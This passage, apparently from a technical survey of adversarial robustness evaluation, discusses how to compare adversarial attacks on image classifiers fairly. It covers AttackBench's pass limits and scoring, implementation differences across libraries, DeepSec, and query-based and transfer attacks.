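| | Unchanged images | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 1.74 | Average of the two attacks |
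|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% | 50.6% |

The average in the last column understates the difference. Here the $L_2$ ball contains the $L_\infty$ cube, so a model that withstands every $L_2$ change to an image also withstands every $L_\infty$ change. Accuracy under both is therefore the $L_2$ figure, and the nearest-neighbour classifier leads by 25 points instead of the average's 5. When neither set contains the other, the evaluator has to check each image under both attacks. A model with 70% accuracy under one attack and 60% under the other could withstand both on anywhere from 30% to 60% of the images.

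Training against both kinds of change hardly helped. A version of TRADES trained this way had 28.6% robust accuracy under the $L_2$ attack. The paper's results on digits are less reliable. The nearest-neighbour classifier's reported robust accuracy is 85.4% in the $L_2$ ball but 79.4% in the smaller $L_\infty$ set inside it. If the test images were the same, these figures can't both be exact, because robust accuracy can't be lower in the smaller set.

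### When coverage matters and when one error is enough

Measuring robust accuracy requires only one adversarial input per image, so searching for the rest of the region would waste computation. An attacker who can follow gradients may also need only one, however small the region is.

Coverage matters more to someone who wants to repair the model. Marzari and colleagues suggest adding the failing inputs to the training data, or using them to block unsafe actions while the system runs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) lists failing regions during training and reports that this leads to fewer rounds of checking and retraining, although its networks certify that a control system is safe and aren't classifiers. For repair, a method that finds a small part of every region is often more useful than one that covers 87% of the total but misses a whole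 strip, because one example may be enough to reveal each fault.

The size of the region also matters when changes are random, such as sensor noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* considers a weaker requirement than full robustness, under which the model may fail on a small share $\rho$ of the changes. Full robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. For some classes of problem, the weaker requirement needs no more data than ordinary learning and barely reduces accuracy, even when $\rho$ is very small. But it offers little protection against a deliberate attack, since the linear classifier that fails on $10^{-194}$ of the ball would meet it for any practical $\rho$.

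Attackers also benefit from coverage when a defence adds noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. An isolated adversarial input rarely works against it, because most of the noisy copies land outside the adversarial region. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked smoothed networks with the centres of PARADE's boxes. They measured each attack's strength by the radius around it within which the smoothed network provably kept giving the wrong answer. PARADE's average radius was about two to six times that of the individual attacks used to build the boxes.

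The comparison favours PARADE somewhat, because Dimitrov and colleagues chose the noise level at which PARADE did best and used it for every method. They also built all the attacks on the networks without noise. An attack aimed directly at the smoothed network could do better, even with no proof about a region.

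## Comparing attacks under equal conditions

To tell which of two attacks is better, an evaluator has to run both on the same models and inputs, with the same norm, model access, computing budget and tuning effort. Papers that introduce new attacks rarely meet all these conditions. Cinà and colleagues built the AttackBench benchmark because each new attack seemed to beat its predecessors, but every paper had used its own models, metrics, code and computing budget.

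### Passes, iterations and seconds

Many papers give every attack the same number of iterations, but the amount of computation per iteration varies between attacks. DDN uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The version of DeepFool in ART, a widely used attack library, made 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, or about six passes per iteration if each iteration has one forward pass. A limit of 1,000 iterations would allow DDN 2,000 passes and this version of DeepFool about 6,000.

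Forward and backward passes need separate counts because they can take different amounts of time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, DDN's 1,000 passes of each kind take as long as 3,000 forward passes, while DeepFool's 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes take as long as 3,666. DeepFool would then get 22% more computation, although both attacks make 2,000 passes in total.

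Running time covers all of an attack's computation, but it also depends on the hardware and the code. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the original code for APGD took 709 seconds in $L_2$, while the version in the AdvLib library took 277 seconds, even though it made slightly more passes through the network. Counting passes avoids this dependence but leaves out work done outside the network, such as the small optimisation problem that the Brendel attack solves at every step. An evaluator should therefore limit the number of passes and also report the running time.

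### How AttackBench works

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the model and doesn't change the attack's code. The wrapper counts the forward and backward passes for each image and saves the smallest adversarial change the attack has produced so far. After 2,000 passes, it stops giving the attack access to the real model. Every further forward pass returns the correct class and every backward pass returns a gradient of zero, as the extended version by Cinà and colleagues explains. The attack can finish without crashing, but it can't make any more progress.

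AttackBench saves the best change an attack finds, which helps implementations that would otherwise return their last point. Its score can therefore be better than the result of calling the same library directly.

An attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step can take 1,000 steps within the limit. A fixed-budget attack has to divide these steps among its ten runs at different values of $\varepsilon$, so each run gets about 100.

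The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. The tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The five CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, two adversarially trained networks, one with a certified defence and one that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The four ImageNet models are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

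Cinà and colleagues report a total of 815 experiments, but their counts add up to 650. They ran all 102 implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models (510 experiments) and 35 of them on the four ImageNet models (140 experiments). The difference of 165 equals the number of $L_\infty$ experiments on CIFAR-10 (33 implementations on five models), so the total may include a second set of those, though the paper doesn't say so.

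The table shows the three best attacks in each norm, with their optimality scores in percent, averaged over the models.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| $L_1$ | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
| $L_2$ | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
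| $L_\infty$ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

APGD ranks high in three of the four norms, although it is a fixed-budget attack. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn. BIM is PGD without the random start. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack, and VFGA is a fast attack that changes few pixels.

Scores are higher on ImageNet partly because none of the models tested there is built to mask gradients. The reference also pools only 6 to 10 implementations per norm on ImageNet, compared with up to 42 on CIFAR-10, so it may be easier to match.

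Members of the AttackBench team also created σ-zero, FMN, DDN and the AdvLib library. The team's code is public, so others can check the results. But the models and test images are also public, and Cinà and colleagues warn that someone could tune an attack to them or build the answers into its code. They suggest using a hidden test set to prevent this. In a 2025 summary, they name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks but add no new scores.

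AttackBench compares attacks across every perturbation budget but under only one limit on computation. On ImageNet in $L_1$, the EAD attack scored 90.7% with 609 passes per image, while APGD scored 98.0% with 1,366. With a limit of 600 passes, EAD might well score higher. An evaluator who needs a fast attack for adversarial training can't learn from the ranking which one is best at 50 passes.

### The same attack in different code

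APGD scored 90.9% in $L_1$ on CIFAR-10 with the original code, but about 26% with the version in ART. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points, whereas the original starts from one. If each start uses the 200 passes meant for a whole run, a single run uses 1,000. The limit on passes then ends the search after two values of $\varepsilon$, long before it can find a small one.

Cinà and colleagues cite these restarts as the main difference, but they may not explain the whole gap. On the undefended network, the ART version averaged about 1,500 passes per image, so it can't have reached the limit on every image. The restarts also did much less harm in $L_2$ than in $L_1$. On the same network, ART's version scored 95.8% and the original 97.9% in $L_2$, compared with 12% and 96% in $L_1$.

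The gap on ImageNet is as large, but there the original code does badly. It scored 36.2% in $L_2$ and 39.1% in $L_\infty$, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The loss can't be the whole explanation either, because on CIFAR-10 in $L_2$ the original was about two points better than AdvLib's version. The paper's table of top attacks is also inconsistent with these scores, because it lists the two versions together for $L_2$ on ImageNet, as if their results were similar.

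No library is reliable for every attack. Foolbox's version of FMN matched the original in $L_1$ and $L_\infty$, but averaged 54% in $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% for the original. AdvLib had many of the best implementations, but its $L_2$ version of PGD averaged 55%, compared with 80% for Foolbox's. These differences are far larger than those between the leading attacks, so an attack reported to beat FMN in $L_2$ may beat only one library's version of it.

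Some implementations didn't work. The original code for the Brendel attack crashes unless all its starting points are misclassified. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails if an image's label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's $L_0$ version of FMN crashes during projection.

One odd result casts doubt on some of the scores. In the extended results by Cinà and colleagues, the TorchAttacks version of APGD for $L_2$ made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, about the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. By definition, an attack that finds nothing should have an optimality score of 0, but the listed score is 66.2%. Its average score over the five models is 63%, which kept it off the list of the five worst attacks.

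A respectable score is therefore suspect when the attack's success rate is low. This hardly affects the top of the ranking, where most attacks succeeded on at least 97% of the images. The exception is VFGA, which scored 71.2% on ImageNet with a success rate of only 63.6%.

### What an average over models hides

DDN and APGD have the same average in $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, but they reach it in different ways:

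| Model | DDN | APGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Adversarially trained (Stutz and colleagues) | 97.9 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| Adversarially trained (Wang and colleagues) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| $k$ largest activations | 83.2 | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| Average of all five | 92.9 | 92.9 | 75.4 |
| Average without the last model | 95.3 | 92.9 | 94.0 |

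DDN beats APGD on four of the five models. APGD ties with DDN overall only because it does much better on the fifth, which has masked gradients. That model affects FAB even more. FAB's average in $L_2$ isn't in the top five, but it would be second-best if that model were excluded.

Whether the masked model belongs in the average depends on what the evaluator needs. Someone choosing an attack for ordinary adversarially trained networks should ignore it and would do well with DDN or FAB. Someone testing an unfamiliar defence has to expect masked gradients, so a score of 1.2% is a serious warning. An average over five models gives the masked model a weight of one fifth, which reflects only how many models of each kind the benchmark includes. The scores for each model are more useful than the average because an evaluator can look up the models most similar to their own.

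### Are default settings fair?

Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings, so that they couldn't favour an attack by tuning it or handicap one by misconfiguring it. The results also show what users get when they install a library and run it unchanged. The main exception was the Carlini and Wagner attack, which normally runs up to 10,000 steps for each of several weights $c$. It would have used up the limit during the first weight, so they shortened the search to fit.

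ART's default of five restarts shows how default settings can still make a comparison unfair. Five restarts are sensible for running the attack at one $\varepsilon$ with plenty of time, but a poor choice when ten runs share 2,000 passes. Changing the number of restarts might have raised the score a great deal. The low score therefore describes this implementation under this limit and is little evidence of the quality of APGD.

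The alternative is to tune every attack, which is fair only if each gets the same amount of tuning. FAB's results in the earlier tests by Pintor and colleagues show that tuning can matter far more than the choice of attack. An author who tries 50 settings for a new attack and one for each rival will probably report an improvement even if there is none.

To tune attacks equally, an evaluator can, for example, try 20 configurations of each attack on images outside the test set, then use the best one for the whole test set. If the evaluator instead keeps the best of 20 runs for each test image, the attack has used 20 times as many passes, and the comparison should count them all. Equal numbers of trials still favour attacks with few hyperparameters, since 20 trials explore one hyperparameter well but barely explore five. This advantage is fair because real users face the same tuning problem.

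### Attacks taken apart and recombined

Nearly all of the best attacks in AttackBench rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. But the attacks differ in many ways at once, so the ranking doesn't show which feature helps.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tackled this by splitting known attacks into parts and recombining them. They chose among:

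- four losses, including cross-entropy, a Carlini and Wagner loss and DLR
- three ways of weighting the input coordinates, taken from DeepFool, from an older attack called JSMA, or none
- three norms ($L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$)
- a random start or none
- the tanh substitution of Carlini and Wagner or none
- four rules for taking steps

That makes $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 576$ attacks, eight of which were already known. The tests used seven datasets: phishing websites, two collections of network traffic, malware, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had one ordinary model and one adversarially trained model.

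On digits, Sheatsley and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 iterations in ten trials and measured the normalised change needed to bring accuracy below 1%. In $L_2$, the best new combination needed 0.12, while the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 0.24 and ranked 69th of 192. The gap was much smaller in $L_\infty$, where the best combination needed 0.22, APGD with DLR 0.24 and PGD 0.29. The best of 192 attacks will look somewhat better than it is because some of its lead is luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the twofold difference in $L_2$.

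Some attack components helped only in certain norms. A random start changes nearly every pixel, so it uses up most of an $L_0$ budget before the attack takes its first step. The tanh substitution made attacks worse in $L_\infty$.

The 1% threshold produced a misleading result for DeepFool and FAB. Both lowered accuracy very steeply with very small changes, but neither got it below 1%, so both counted as needing an infinite change. Sheatsley and colleagues take this as a reason to judge attacks over the whole range of budgets. Some of their versions of known attacks also differed from the published ones. For instance, they set the weight of FAB's pull towards the original input to zero, so a low rank for their "FAB" isn't strong evidence against the attack Croce and Hein published.

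No single attack was best at every budget. Across their experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ranking depended heavily on the kind of data, whether the model was adversarially trained, the norm, and the amount of computation. How much one component of an attack helped also depended on the components combined with it. A ranking from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about which attack to use on a malware classifier.

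### Two kinds of best attack

Both projects compare each attack with a hypothetical best attack. AttackBench builds this reference from the smallest change found for each input. Sheatsley and colleagues use whichever attack lowers the classifier's accuracy most at each budget, which gives the lower envelope of the robustness curves. They rank attacks by the area between each attack's curve and this envelope.

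Suppose attack A needs changes of size 1, 3 and 4 on three inputs, and attack B needs 3, 1 and 4. Their robustness curves are identical, so the envelope is the same curve and both attacks look perfect when measured against it. AttackBench's reference instead uses the smaller change for each input, which gives 1, 1 and 4, and each attack scores $4/6$, or 67%. At a budget of 2, the envelope shows a robust accuracy of 67%, although the two attacks together break two of the three inputs.

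AttackBench's reference is therefore the better estimate of the model's robustness. The envelope measures how well an attacker could do by choosing one attack for a known budget. This is more practical, because an attacker would have to run every attack on every input to match AttackBench's reference.

The two projects also treat computation differently. Instead of setting a limit, Sheatsley and colleagues add its cost to the size of the change:

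$$B = \|v\|_p + \theta\,T,$$

where $T$ is the computing time and $\theta$ says how much the attacker cares about it. Suppose one attack finds a change of 0.20 in 0.5 seconds and another finds a change of 0.24 in 0.1 seconds. With $\theta = 0$, the slower attack wins by 0.20 to 0.24. With $\theta = 0.1$, both cost 0.25, and with any higher $\theta$ the faster one wins. This rewards speed, which AttackBench's score doesn't, but nobody has a natural exchange rate between seconds and pixel changes. The ranking also depends on how fast the machine is.

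### What a smaller set of attacks loses

Running 42 implementations on a new model is impractical, but a well-chosen pair can score nearly as well as all of them together. For $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, we can run DDN and APGD and keep the smaller change for each image. On each model, this must score at least as well as the better of the two attacks. From the table above, its average is therefore at least 94.8%, compared with 92.9% for either attack alone. The other 40 or so implementations together add at most 5.2 points.

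This estimate is slightly generous, because it picks the pair after seeing the results. The loss also varies between models. On the model with the certified defence, no implementation scored above 88.7%, so the best results for different images must have come from different attacks, and a larger pool helps more there. The digit results of Sheatsley and colleagues suggest a larger loss when the set contains only well-known attacks. By the 1% criterion, the best of these attacks in $L_2$ needed twice as large a change as the best combination did.

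Testing only a few attacks distorts a comparison more when the best result among them serves as the reference. If researchers compare a new attack with only two weak ones, the new attack will be close to the best result on every input and score nearly 100%. They can avoid this by comparing their results with AttackBench's stored distances, provided they use the same models and images.

### DeepSec

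The DeepSec platform, published by Ling and colleagues in 2019, was an earlier attempt at a uniform comparison. It tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models. Cinà and colleagues object that it used one arbitrary perturbation budget and had no score for ranking the attacks.

In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Nicholas Carlini argued that faulty implementations in DeepSec made attacks look much weaker than they were. He also objected that DeepSec tested defences with adversarial inputs made for undefended models and judged each defence by its average result over the attacks instead of its result against the strongest one.

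Averaging success rates across attacks can hide a defence's weakness to one of them. Suppose three attacks succeed on 5%, 5% and 95% of the images against one defence, and on 40% each against another. The first defence has the lower average, 35% compared with 40%, but an attacker will choose the attack that works, which leaves that defence with at most 5% robust accuracy. The second keeps up to 60%, or less if the three attacks succeed on different images.

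DeepSec applied the same procedure to every attack and defence, but its results still contained errors, so uniform conditions aren't enough for a fair comparison. A shared platform can make errors worse, because one bug affects every comparison that uses the code. AttackBench reduces this risk by testing several implementations of each attack, so that a faulty one stands out.

### Attackers who see only scores or labels

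Some attacks work without the target model's gradients. Score-based attacks use the model's output for each class, while label-based attacks use only the predicted class. Neither can make backward passes, so the natural limit for a fair comparison is the number of forward passes through the target. Cinà and colleagues plan to extend AttackBench to gradient-free attacks in this way.

Attacks that use only a model's scores or labels shouldn't be ranked with gradient attacks. Estimating a gradient by changing one colour value at a time takes 3,072 extra forward passes on a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack limited to 2,000 passes would run out before its first step. Practical score-based attacks avoid estimating the full gradient, but they still get far less information from each pass than gradient attacks do. A label gives even less information than a score, and an attacker may need ten queries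 just to locate the decision boundary precisely along one line.

The query limit has a large effect on the ranking because each query gives so little information. One label-based attack might have a median distance of 3.0 after 1,000 queries and 2.5 after 10,000, while another improves from 4.0 to 1.2. The first is better if the target's owner will soon notice and block the attacker, and the second is better if the attacker can query freely. An evaluator should therefore plot distance against the number of queries. The attacks should also start from the same misclassified input, or the count should include the queries each attack used to find its own.

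At a fixed $\varepsilon$, papers can compare how many queries an attack needs before it succeeds, but averaging over only the successes has the same flaw as the mean distance. Suppose attacks are limited to 1,000 queries per image. One attack breaks five of ten images with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. A second attack breaks the same five with 100 queries each and the other five with 900 each. The first attack averages 100 queries per success and the second 500, although the second is at least as good on every image. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries raises the first attack's average to 550 and leaves the second's at 500, so the second attack correctly ranks higher.

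According to Cinà and colleagues, the 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues tested 15 attacks, some with gradients and some without, on 16 robust models at increasing perturbation budgets and numbers of queries. But Dong and colleagues compared the resulting curves only by eye.

### Attacks transferred from another model

An attacker without access to the target can make adversarial inputs using a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Sheatsley and colleagues explain that this works because models trained on similar data have similar decision boundaries. The result depends on the substitute as well as the attack. If one paper uses a substitute with the target's architecture and training data and another uses a quite different network, their success rates aren't comparable. In a fair comparison, researchers test every attack with the same substitutes, preferably several,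 and report the results for each substitute.

The attacks also need the same perturbation budget, and each should be allowed to use all of it. The closest adversarial input for the substitute lies on the substitute's decision boundary, which is unlikely to match the target's exactly. A minimum-norm attack that stops at the substitute's boundary is therefore at a disadvantage against a fixed-budget attack that uses the full budget.

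This makes the transfer test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, hard to interpret. The iterative attack may have transferred better than the attack with the smallest changes because of how it searches, or only because its changes were 77% larger. Scaling up the smaller changes to the same size before testing them on the target would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

An author who tries 20 settings for a transfer attack and keeps the one that works best on the target has used the target's outputs, which an attacker without access wouldn't have. The tuning should use other models instead. Sending several candidates per image and counting any success also relies on the target's outputs. If each of 20 candidates has an independent 10% chance of fooling the target, at least one succeeds on about 88% of the images, but the attack now makes 20 queries per image and is no longer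 a pure transfer attack.
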